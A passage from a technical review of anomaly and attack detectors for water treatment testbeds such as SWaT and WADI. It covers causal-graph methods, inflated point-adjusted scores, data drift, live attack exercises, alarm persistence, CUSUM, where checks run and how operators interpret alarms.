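Two other approaches use the plant's design to choose which relations to model. *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* describes AICrit, whose developers used SWaT's piping and instrumentation diagram to construct ten relations between sensors and actuators. AICrit found 24 of the 36 attacks with no false alarms. It missed the stealthy ones, in which the attackers changed a reading slowly. Yoong and Heng let a program search for relations, but only among signals that the plant's layout groups together or places next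 to each other. Both approaches require knowledge of the plant, but their alarms refer to relations that an engineer can recognise.

### Causal graphs

*A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* also starts from relations that people supply. It uses networks that predict tank levels from pump states, and a separate forecasting model for each continuous sensor. The separate models can't learn relations between signals, but they help locate the source of an alarm. To remove some of the noise, the detector estimates how much a possible attack contributes to the prediction errors. It then applies a statistical test for extreme values instead of a fixed threshold. The paper reports the highest F1 in its comparison and no false alarms on SWaT. Since the researchers chose the causal links in advance, this result supports using known causes but doesn't show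 that a model can discover them.

Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the links from data in *Causal Graph Profiling via Structural Divergence for Robust Anomaly Detection*. Their system, CGAD, uses the DYNOTEARS algorithm, which expresses each signal as a linear combination of other signals at the same moment and signals at earlier moments. The algorithm keeps the number of links small and allows no loops among links within the same moment. CGAD learns one graph from normal data and another from attack data, so it is not a normal-only detector.

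To classify a new stretch of data, CGAD learns a third graph from that stretch alone and measures its distance to the other two:

distance(G₁, G₂) = links only in G₁ + links only in G₂

CGAD reports an attack if the new graph is closer to the attack graph than to the normal one. Suppose the normal graph has the links MV101 → FIT101, FIT101 → LIT101 and P101 → LIT101, and the attack graph has only the first. If LIT101 freezes, the algorithm may find only the link from MV101 to FIT101. The new graph then differs from the normal graph by two links and matches the attack graph, so CGAD correctly raises an alarm.

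However, the algorithm can detect a link only when the signals change. If nothing switches and the level stays constant for a while in a healthy plant, it may find no links. In this example, the distances would be 3 and 1, and CGAD would raise a false alarm. *A Causality-Inspired Approach* reports a similar weakness in another causal method, which performs much worse when attack data consist largely of constant values, as SWaT's do.

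The attack graph merges attacks on different devices and stages, which break different relations. Malarkkan and colleagues argue that attacks share recurring disruptions, so one graph can also help detect new attacks. A utility that has never recorded an attack would have no attack data to learn the graph from.

### Point adjustment

CGAD's F1 score is "point-adjusted". In the usual form of this adjustment, one alarm anywhere in an attack makes every row of that attack count as detected. False alarms still count row by row.

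For example, a recording might have 5,000 rows, 500 of them from a single attack. A detector might raise an alarm in 5 of the attack rows and 45 of the 4,500 normal rows.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rows counted as found | 5 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector is in alarm for 1% of the attack and 1% of normal operation, so it can't tell them apart. On the real data, a program that raised alarms at random in 1% of the rows of the 2015 attack file would hit nearly every attack longer than a few minutes. Its adjusted F1 would be about 0.96, far above the graph network's unadjusted 0.77.

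The argument for point adjustment is that an operator needs one timely alarm per attack, not an alarm every second. That is reasonable, but each separate false alarm should then also count as one event. By that count, the random detector in the example has up to 45 false events and one correct one.

*PhaseNet++* (2026), which looks for anomalies in the frequencies of the signals, scores each window of data without the adjustment. It also sets its threshold without attack labels, at the 99th percentile of the validation scores. Its F1 therefore can't be compared with CGAD's, even though both were measured on SWaT.

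### Long attacks, thresholds and test sets

Scoring every row separately creates the opposite problem, because one long attack on the filtration stage can largely determine the score. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* reports that this attack makes up more than 40% of all attack rows in one place and about 60% in another. At 60%, a detector that marked this attack perfectly and found nothing else would have an F1 of 0.75, which is higher than the autoencoder achieved with five attacks.

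Results from Nijsse and colleagues suggest how uneven detection can be despite a good average. Their detector, trained only on unpoisoned data, had an F1 of 0.77. In each of 20 runs, they chose a few attacks that a poisoner would try to hide. Before any poisoning, the detector flagged an average of 21% of the rows in the chosen attacks, compared with 72% in the others. The long attack was probably never chosen, since the 72% hardly varied between runs.

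Thresholds are another source of difference. The graph network's F1 of 0.77 uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the labelled evaluation data, which a plant without recorded attacks couldn't determine. Kravchik and Shabtai set theirs from a permitted number of false alarms in validation data. But they compared the training and test data to decide which signals to drop, and found that scaling the errors by statistics from the test data gave better results on SWaT.

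Even the test set varies between papers:

- *PhaseNet++* tests on 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows. Attacks therefore make up 21% of its test data, against 12% of the rows in the 2015 attack file. A detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.34 on the first and 0.22 on the second.
- *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses two methods within one paper. For most of its detectors, it divides the rows at random, which lets neighbouring seconds fall into both training and test data. For a recurrent autoencoder, it keeps the rows in order and scores whole sequences. The paper itself warns that the two sets of results have different units.

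The choice of normal test data also matters. All attack windows come from the last four days of the recording. If the normal windows come from the first seven, drift between the two periods makes it easy for a detector to separate the two groups by when they were recorded.

### Drift between the normal and attack days

Kravchik and Shabtai measured drift by comparing each SWaT signal's distribution in the training and test data. LIT101 was almost the same in both, and the analyser AIT401 was slightly offset, but AIT201 had a very different distribution. In the simulated BATADAL data, all but one of the 43 signals were nearly unchanged. A detector that has worked only on simulated data may therefore fail on a real plant for reasons unrelated to attacks. Abdelaty and colleagues also found drift in WADI, where one flow meter never exceeded 2.3 m³/h in training but reached 3.3 m³/h in the test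 data.

*CANDI* (2026), a method for adapting a detector while it is in use, applies a standard statistical test of whether a series keeps returning to a stable level. The test gives no evidence of a stable level in SWaT's test data (p = 0.83). This result somewhat overstates the drift, because the attacks in the test data also push signals away from their usual levels.

Drifting analysers and a scaling error lowered the score of the detector of Nijsse and colleagues. The scaling error affected six pumps and valves that never changed state in the training data. Because their spread was zero, the program divided their values by 0.00000001 instead. If such a device later switched even once, its scaled value jumped by a factor of 100 million. With both problems present, only 16% of the alarms were correct. Removing both raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.756, but Nijsse and colleagues do not report the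 separate effects, so the share due to drift is unknown.

In both cases, the detector was responding to unfamiliar values, and the score nearly tripled without any change to the network. Two papers whose F1 scores differ by a few hundredths may therefore differ mainly in which signals they dropped.

However, a detector without the analysers could find attack 6 only through its consequences. In that attack, the attackers falsified the readings of the analyser AIT202, which turned off a dosing pump. The graph network's alarm included both devices and a pressure sensor.

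The data continued to drift after the 2015 recording. When the researchers applied the graph network trained on 2015 data to attack-free data from 2017, it raised three or four false alarms an hour, repeatedly because of AIT201. Raising the threshold to suit the 2017 data brought the false alarms under control, but the network then detected the 2019 attacks poorly. Training a new network on the 2017 data had the same outcome. The researchers suspect that changes to the testbed's configuration had altered some of the relations.

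### Tests with altered readings

A more direct test of whether a detector checks relations is to give it data that break them while each value stays ordinary. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) did this with four published detectors in *No Need to Know Physics*. During the recorded attacks, they replaced the detector's input readings with normal data from another time, a constant average value, or random values with the usual average and spread. A person looking at the screen would notice that the readings had stopped moving or were jumping at random.

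The table shows the recall of each detector, meaning the share of attack rows it marked.

| Detector | Original data | Earlier normal data | Constant values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, on the SWaT level LIT301 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mined rules of Feng and colleagues, on BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Autoregressive model, on one BATADAL pressure sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
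| Support vector machine from *Learning from Mutants*, on simulated SWaT data | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Constant values are the most revealing case, because the readings in a running water plant never all stay the same for hours. Three of the four detectors missed them. PASAD and the autoregressive model each monitor a single sensor, so they can't check relations between signals. The mined rules do link signals, but many apply only when something happens, such as a valve switching, so constant data can't break them. Two of the three detectors detected the random values, but both missed a milder version.

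These results are less certain for the mined rules, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild that detector from its published description and couldn't reproduce its results on SWaT and WADI. They therefore tested it on BATADAL.

The support vector machine was the most robust detector, and removing parts of it showed why. It receives three sensor readings at one moment and the same three readings 100 time steps later. Without the later readings, it no longer detected constant values. With only one sensor at both moments, it detected none of the substituted readings. A version trained only on normal data was as robust as the original, so the examples from altered control programs did not explain its robustness. The detector was robust because it compared several signals over time, as a tank balance does.

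When all its readings were replaced with genuine normal data from another time, the support vector machine accepted them, as a rule check would. Its recall was 0.96 when only one of its three sensors had its readings replaced, and 0.77 when two did.

None of the four detectors is a neural network, so the study doesn't settle the question for autoencoders or graph networks. An earlier study by Erba and others found that false data could also deceive autoencoders. In their 2019 paper, Kravchik and Shabtai objected that this study assumed an attacker who can send one set of readings to the PLC and another to the detector. They thought it more realistic that both receive the same false reading, and they tested their networks on 18 recorded SWaT attacks under this assumption. They concluded that an attacker could escape detection only by giving up the intended physical effect, and that networks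 trained on data that obey physical laws deserve more trust than others.

The claim depends on where the data are falsified. If the PLC also acts on the false level, the reading has to differ enough from the true level to make the PLC do something wrong, and a detector can find that difference. But Erba and Tippenhauer assume that the attacker alters readings between the controller and the historian, where nothing in the plant responds to them. Kravchik and Shabtai also worked only with recorded data, so they couldn't test how altered readings would affect the physical process.

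Jia and colleagues later tested recurrent forecasting networks for all of SWaT and WADI against an insider who knew the networks completely and could alter the data on their way to the PLCs. They assumed that the plants also had rule checkers, which for SWaT used the 23 rules of Adepu and Mathur. Alterations designed to fool only the networks had limited success because the rule checkers detected them. Alterations designed to evade the rule checkers as well reduced the networks' accuracy by more than 50% on average without triggering a rule alarm. Training the networks on altered examples helped little unless the alterations were large.

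This weakens the claim of robustness, since the false data reach the controllers here too. One important difference between the two studies is that Jia and colleagues altered actuator states as well as sensor readings. They used the sensors' acceptable ranges in the data to judge whether the plant was still under attack, so the physical effect is inferred in this study too. In the first attempt, which had limited success, data that satisfied the networks still broke the rules, so the networks had not learned everything that the 23 short rules express.

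A simpler test, which needs no attacker, would check whether a detector trained only on normal data raises more alarms when only the relations between signals change. Nijsse and colleagues produced suitable data by shifting the pump and valve states in normal data by five minutes relative to the sensors. Each signal kept its usual values, but pumps now appeared to run without flow and flow appeared without pumps. Their fitted rules for SWaT rejected every batch of the shifted data, which they also used to poison a shared detector.

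## Running such a detector in a working plant

Recorded data can't show how a detector performs when attackers choose when to attack, valves wear out, or the historian stops sending data. The closest evidence comes from live exercises on SWaT, in which outside teams attacked the running plant while several detectors were switched on.

### Rule checkers against outside attackers

In 2016 and 2017, SUTD invited teams from companies and universities to attack SWaT at the SWaT Security Showdown. Adepu and Mathur used the event to test Water Defense, a set of process rules that they had coded by hand and placed in the six PLCs alongside the control program. Each PLC checked its rules in every scan. For 2017, they added more rules and a second copy of the full set, which ran on a Linux computer and took its data from the historian.

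The organisers sent the attackers technical details of the plant a month in advance, along with published descriptions of the detectors, and awarded more points for getting past more detectors. In 2017, each of the five attack teams had two four-hour sessions to explore the plant and prepare, with help from SWaT's engineer, and then two hours to attack. Attackers playing insiders could touch the equipment and use the PLC programming software, but those playing outside criminals could do neither.

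The judges recorded 31 successful attacks in 2017. The rules in the PLCs detected 21 of them (68%), and the same rules at the historian detected 24 (77%).

| Target of the attack | Attacks | Detected in the PLCs | Detected at the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pumps, pressure, tank levels, chemical dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Data or commands in the PLCs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operators' displays | 3 | 2 | 2 |
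| Data stored in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remote input/output units | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three attacks on the historian account for the whole difference between the two copies. The attackers changed values in transit to the historian or inside it, so the PLCs still had the correct values and their rules held.

Neither copy detected the attacks on the remote input/output units, which connect the sensors and actuators to a PLC. In most of these attacks, someone pulled out a cable or a pin. The PLC then kept using the last values it had received, which satisfied every rule because they came from normal operation. The attacks lasted only a few seconds. Adepu and Mathur expect that longer ones would have caused an alarm, but did not test this.

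Among the attacks on the process itself, the rules missed one in which a team switched P101 on and off by hand and another that changed a chemical dose. They detected a different team's attack that switched P101 on and off through the operator display.

The 2016 results were weaker, with 10 of 18 attacks detected. Six of the eight missed attacks did not disturb the process while the judges were observing. Several of them only blanked or froze the operators' screens, which process rules cannot detect. The other two exposed gaps in the rules. One attacker opened the valve MV301 when no backwash was under way, and another started a dosing pump that should have stayed in reserve.

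Before the first event, Adepu and Mathur tested Water Defense with 37 attacks of their own, and it detected 33 (89%). Across both events, it detected 63% of the attacks by outside teams. People who write the rules tend to think of attacks that the rules cover, so a detector's score against its developers' own attacks is probably too high.

The events provide less evidence about false alarms. The judges recorded only attacks that achieved their aim, so nobody checked the alarms that sounded during failed attempts. Adepu and Mathur report no false alarms from either copy in normal operation around and after the 2017 event. However, they don't count alarms caused by MV101 opening too slowly, because the rules cannot distinguish a natural failure from an attack.

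### The later exercises

iTrust has since repeated the event under the name Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS). More than ten detection systems ran side by side for four days in 2019, according to iTrust, whose judges included staff of PUB, Singapore's water agency. The published data are useful for testing new detectors, but they contain few results for the old ones. When iTrust released the recording of the 2020 exercise, it removed the responses of the detectors.

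*AICrit* (2023) reports how the detector of that name performed in the 2021 exercise. The detector combines neural networks that predict sensor readings with rules for valves and pumps that a decision tree learns from data. Attackers working remotely carried out 27 successful attacks on SWaT. AICrit detected 23 of them and raised no false alarms.

The paper reports a detection rate of 95.83%, or 23 of 24, because it leaves out three of the four missed attacks. Two of those had no effect. In one, the attackers closed MV101 when it was already closed. Excluding these two is reasonable for a detector of process anomalies. In the third, the attackers set the flow reading at FIT101 to zero, which AICrit would easily have detected, but they had already brought down the historian. All the detectors received their data from a copy of that historian, so they all lost their data at once. An attacker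 who can do this has defeated the detector, so it seems fairer to count the attack as a miss, which gives 23 of 25, or 92%. A detector could also raise an alarm when it loses its data.

In the fourth missed attack, the attackers started P101 before the level in T301 had fallen to Low. The controller would not have started the pump at that level, but it would have let a pump that was already running continue. AICrit's rules allowed the pump to be running at that level because they did not account for how the plant had reached that state.

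Adepu and Mathur had by then developed their hand-written rules further under the name Distributed Attack Detection (DAD), and these rules reached the same detection rate as AICrit. In 2022, DAD's rules and AICrit's models together detected 19 of 22 attacks. They raised three false alarms, all while the plant was returning to normal after an attack.

None of these results comes from a utility's working plant. Around the end of 2017, iTrust announced a project to develop a learned detector, test it at SUTD and then "likely" install it in selected plants across Singapore. The *DCS25 Program* (2025), from a conference on the security of such systems, still lists a talk by Mathur and a colleague on scaling up this type of detector. A published trial in a real utility, with a count of false alarms over months, would be much stronger evidence than another exercise on SWaT.

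### Learned detectors on the live testbed

Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe the problems they had running learned detectors on the SWaT testbed. They write with city-scale plants in mind, but they ran their experiments on the testbed.

The worst failure was in a probabilistic neural network, a classifier that compares new data with stored examples of normal operation and attacks. It detected more than 99% of the attacks in recorded data, with almost no false alarms. On the running plant, according to *AICrit*, its detection rate fell to 1.3% and its false alarm rate rose to 87%. The 87% may be the share of alarms that were false rather than the share of normal operating time spent in alarm. Raman and colleagues found that the network could not detect types of attack missing from its training data, which accounts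 for part of the fall. *AICrit* attributes the fall to changes in the plant, ageing parts and brief glitches in the data.

Models trained only on normal data can detect new attacks, but four simple ones raised too many false alarms. On SWaT data, false alarms made up 35% of all alarms for a nearest-neighbour method, 49% for an isolation forest, 56% for a support vector machine and 64% for PCA. Kravchik and Shabtai had reported a precision of 0.92 for PCA on the 2015 recording, so only 8% of the flagged rows were false. The two studies used different settings, and the gap suggests that the results depend heavily on them.

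Separate models for each flow meter and level sensor, which predicted a sensor's next value from its past values, gave better results. They detected nearly all the attacks on those sensors without false alarms. However, Raman and colleagues found that the models missed stealthy attacks because they contained no information about how the devices affect one another.

The researchers also gave autoencoders different amounts of information about the plant's layout. Six small models, one per stage, detected attacks better than three models for groups of stages or one model for the whole plant, and they needed less computing. AICrit, which relies on the plant's drawings, was even more accurate. A utility that uses a learned detector therefore also needs somebody who knows the plant.

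### From flagged rows to alarms

A detector classifies each row of data, but an operator has to respond to alarms. The nine fitted rules of Nijsse and colleagues flag 0.36% of normal rows. At one row every five seconds, that is about 62 false alarms a day if each flagged row raises an alarm.

Ti-iLSTM flags far more. Joshi and colleagues report 342 false alarms among 16,496 rows that their rules had marked normal, a rate of 2.07%. At one row per second, that is about 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes, of false alarms in a day of normal operation. Raising the network's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut this to about 380 seconds, but the network would miss 11% of the rows that the rules marked anomalous.

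Even the 30-minute figure is optimistic, because it counts only disagreements with the rules. If the rules mark healthy operation as anomalous and the network flags it too, the operator gets a false alarm that the figure leaves out. The network flagged 46% of all test rows, so in a plant that resembled the test data, it would be in alarm for about 11 hours a day.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only after several flags in a row. If false flags were independent, this would work very well. The expected number of false alarms a day would be about N × pᵏ, where N is the number of rows a day, p is the false flag rate and k is the number of consecutive flags required.

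| Flags required in a row | Nine rules, false alarms per day | Added delay | Ti-iLSTM, false alarms per day | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | None | 1,800 | None |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 s | 37 | 1 s |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 s | 0.8 | 2 s |

False flags in a real plant are not independent, so its operators should not expect these numbers. The flags usually come in runs, because a condition that breaks a rule in one second tends to last into the next. If water reaches FIT101 three seconds after MV101 opens, a valve rule with no waiting time produces three flags at every opening. An alarm that requires three flags in a row would still go off each time, while requiring four would prevent these false alarms. The persistence time must therefore be longer than the longest harmless run, which an engineer can find only in the plant's own data.

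Flags that come in runs also have an advantage, since a program can merge each run into one alarm. The program opens an alarm once it has seen the required number of flags and closes it only after the signal has been normal for, say, a minute. The 1,800 flagged seconds might then become 600 alarms a day or only 30, so a paper on a detector for live use should report the number of alarms per day as well as the share of flagged rows.

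The acceptable delay depends on the rule. When Adepu and Mathur held the reading of LIT101 constant and let P101 empty the tank, the pump's flow fell to zero in about ten seconds once the water ran out. A one-minute delay on the rule linking P101 to FIT201 would leave the pump running dry for most of that minute. The same delay matters little for the tank-balance rule, because at the flow rates of the MiniCPS simulation the true level drops by only 27 mm in a minute and the tank takes many minutes to empty.

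Attackers can also exploit a strict persistence rule, because a single normal row resets the count. In the 2021 exercise, one team repeatedly switched P101 and P102 on and off to wear them out. Such an attack might never break a rule for enough consecutive rows to raise an alarm. Requiring three flags among the last five rows would be harder to evade.

AICrit uses a method called cumulative sum (CUSUM), which takes into account how large the errors are as well as how often they occur. For errors in one direction, it keeps a running total:

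new total = max(0, old total + residual − slack)

The slack is a small allowance for normal errors. While the residuals stay below it, the total remains at or near zero, but a lasting error makes the total grow until it crosses a limit. AICrit takes the limit from the highest total in normal data and keeps a second total for errors in the other direction.

For example, if LIT101 freezes while only P101 is running, the true level falls a further 0.454 mm below the reading every second. With a slack of 0.25 mm, the CUSUM total grows by about 0.2 mm per second and passes a limit of 5 mm after 25 seconds. Raman and colleagues compared CUSUM with three other ways of judging prediction errors during live attacks. CUSUM was the fastest, and with suitable forecasting models it detected attacks in under nine seconds.

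CUSUM also never detects an attacker who keeps the error just below the slack. Increasing the slack to reduce false alarms lets such an attacker cause larger errors undetected.

### Where the check runs

Process rules take so little computing that they can run within a PLC's scan cycle. Adepu and Mathur wrote theirs in ladder logic and structured text, a PLC language that looks like ordinary program code. They warn that a PLC may have no capacity left for a very large rule set, which is one reason they built the historian version. A computer takes 0.05 seconds to check the 17,737 rules that Feng and colleagues mined, but a PLC repeats its scan every few milliseconds, so a set of that size should run on a server.

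iTrust's *Technologies* describes a third possible location, small separate devices that connect by wire to the sensors and actuators. Each location leaves something out.

| Location | Data it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the PLC | The values the controller acts on | An attacker who rewrites the PLC program can delete the check |
| Separate device wired to the sensors and actuators | The signals before they reach the network | Extra hardware and wiring |
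| Server connected to the historian | The values that the historian logs | Fails when the historian fails, and misses signals that nobody logs |

For older plants whose controllers cannot take extra code, iTrust offers a historian-based version called Argus. Adepu and Mathur recommend running the check both in the PLC and at the historian. *AICrit* also recommends distributing detectors, following the loss of the historian in 2021.

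A neural network needs more computing power than a few rules. Joshi and colleagues designed Ti-iLSTM to run on a PLC and tested it on a Raspberry PLC, an industrial computer built around a Raspberry Pi, with 4 GB of memory. This device is much closer to an ordinary computer than the Allen-Bradley controllers in SWaT are.

The network's process used 709 MB of memory there, about 100,000 times the 7 KB its weights need. Joshi and colleagues give no breakdown, but most of the memory probably went to Python and TensorFlow, the large machine-learning library they used. The test data may also have contributed. All 123 WADI signals for the 271,916 test rows would take up about 270 MB at eight bytes per value, if the program loaded them all at once.

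The memory measurements are doubtful. Joshi and colleagues report 701 MB in use on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and 709 MB on the PLC, and they describe the difference as an increase in usage. They also report that 81.6% of system memory was in use on the laptop and 81.7% on the PLC, which would be an unlikely coincidence for two machines with such different amounts of memory. Both sets of figures may be snapshots of the same machine.

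The laptop experiments have a similar problem. Five of them include the same configuration, with a window of ten rows, 16 units and a threshold of 0.5, but its memory use rose with each experiment in the order the paper presents them: 798, 921, 987, 1,053 and 1,098 MB. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 also appears to increase memory use from 1,063 to 1,355 MB, although the threshold is a single number. The process probably held on to memory from one experiment to the next, so the figures are a poor measure of how much memory the network needs.

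On the laptop, the network processed the validation data in about one second. If that covers all of the roughly 30,000 windows, each took about 0.03 milliseconds, so a much slower computer could still keep up with one row per second. Joshi and colleagues publish no run time for the PLC, and they did not measure the network's effect on the scan cycle, its worst-case delay or its power consumption. A controller has to finish every scan on time, which an average speed does not guarantee.

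An engineer could run the network without Python by copying its 1,745 parameters into a PLC program and writing the calculation in structured text. Each window takes about 8,600 multiplications, plus the nonlinear functions that compute the gates. Whether this fits into one scan depends on the controller. A cautious design would spread the calculation over many scans, which is possible because the network has to produce only one result per second.

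### What the operator sees

A broken rule gives the operator two or three devices to inspect. In the 2021 exercise, attackers interfered with the backwash of the filtration membranes, and AICrit's alert was "MV301 is closed but P602 is running". Adepu and Mathur give the example of an alarm raised because MV101 is closed even though the level in T101 is at or below Low. This alarm limits the search to one valve and one sensor, but it does not show whether the valve is stuck, the level sensor is wrong or someone has broken in. Adepu and Mathur add that the search becomes harder when several rules break at once.

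A neural network that monitors the whole plant usually produces one score, which does not show where the problem is. Attribution methods try to trace the score back to individual signals. The simplest method ranks the signals by prediction error so that the operator can check the one with the largest error first. More complex methods change the inputs slightly to see how the score responds, or calculate the same sensitivity from the network's weights.

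Earlier studies suggested that attribution was fairly reliable, but they tested few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai correctly located 8 of 10 SWaT attacks from the largest errors, and another study tested only two attacks. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) trained five types of detector and applied eight attribution methods to 156 manipulations of single signals from SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant.

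Ranking by prediction error performed poorly in this test. The more elaborate methods did better, but only when the data they analysed coincided with the start of the anomaly. In practice, a detector often raises its alarm either immediately or long after the start, and the attributions were inaccurate at both times. Immediately after the start, the attack may have left too little trace. Much later, its effects may have spread, so the signal with the largest error can come from a device that was not itself attacked.

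Small manipulations and attacks on devices with only a few states, such as valves that are either open or closed, were also hard to attribute. This is a serious weakness for cause-and-effect detection, since Zhou and colleagues classify 19 of the 36 SWaT attacks as changes to an actuator's state. Combining several attribution methods gave better results than any single one. Fung and colleagues suggest that attribution could be useful when it doesn't have to happen in real time, such as in an investigation after an attack, when engineers can look for the attack's true start.

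*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on a similar effort at the University of Bristol. The researchers combined two detectors and added explanation methods to each. Together, the detectors flagged 40 of SWaT's 41 attacks, which is surprisingly many given that *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* found no observable effect for 18 of the 41. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick, who was not involved, told the magazine that the lack of explanations remains a major barrier to using such detectors in real systems.

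Even with a clear explanation of an alarm, the operator must still decide how to respond, because neither the rules nor the learned models can distinguish an attack from a fault. The two may need different responses. A stuck valve needs a technician, while a compromised PLC may need to be disconnected from the network. Adepu and Mathur leave open what an operator should do after an alarm.

After each successful attack in 2021, the staff had to reset the network connections, restore the control code on the PLCs, return devices from manual to automatic mode and bring the servers back to their earlier state. *AICrit* describes this manual recovery as slow and prone to error.

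### Changes in the plant

A detector that works when installed will eventually raise false alarms as the plant's equipment changes. In the 2015 data, the valve MV101 took seven to nine seconds to open or close. By 2020 it took 12 to 15 seconds, and Raman and colleagues report that AICrit raised false alarms during that year's exercise because it had learned the old delay.

Hand-written rules have the same problem. Adepu and Mathur's rule for refilling T101 gives MV101 12 seconds to open, so a valve that needs 15 seconds would violate the rule at every refill. An engineer can fix this by changing one number, whereas a learned model needs new data. In both cases, the first alarms are useful because they show that the valve is wearing out. Raman and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that reports this kind of ageing to the operators.

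Operators also deliberately change how the plant runs. The level in tank T401 normally stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm in the 2015 data, but it ranged from 250 to 1,000 mm during the 2020 exercise. AICrit raised alarms because its training data contained no levels that low, even though the change in level would still have matched the difference between inflow and outflow.

Before the 2021 exercise, iTrust replaced the filtration membranes, recalibrated sensors and installed new valves and sensors. The new membranes changed the readings of the pressure sensor DPIT301 so much that iTrust had to retrain AICrit. After the retraining, AICrit raised no false alarms in the exercise. A utility that installs a detector and never retrains it should expect a worse result.

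*AICrit* calls for automatic retraining when the average or spread of a signal changes noticeably, but does not specify how often a large plant would need it. An attacker who changes a reading slowly also shifts its average and could trigger retraining, so an engineer should approve each retraining, as with mined rules. The engineer would also need to keep data from before the change to test whether the retrained detector still detects the attacks that the old one did.
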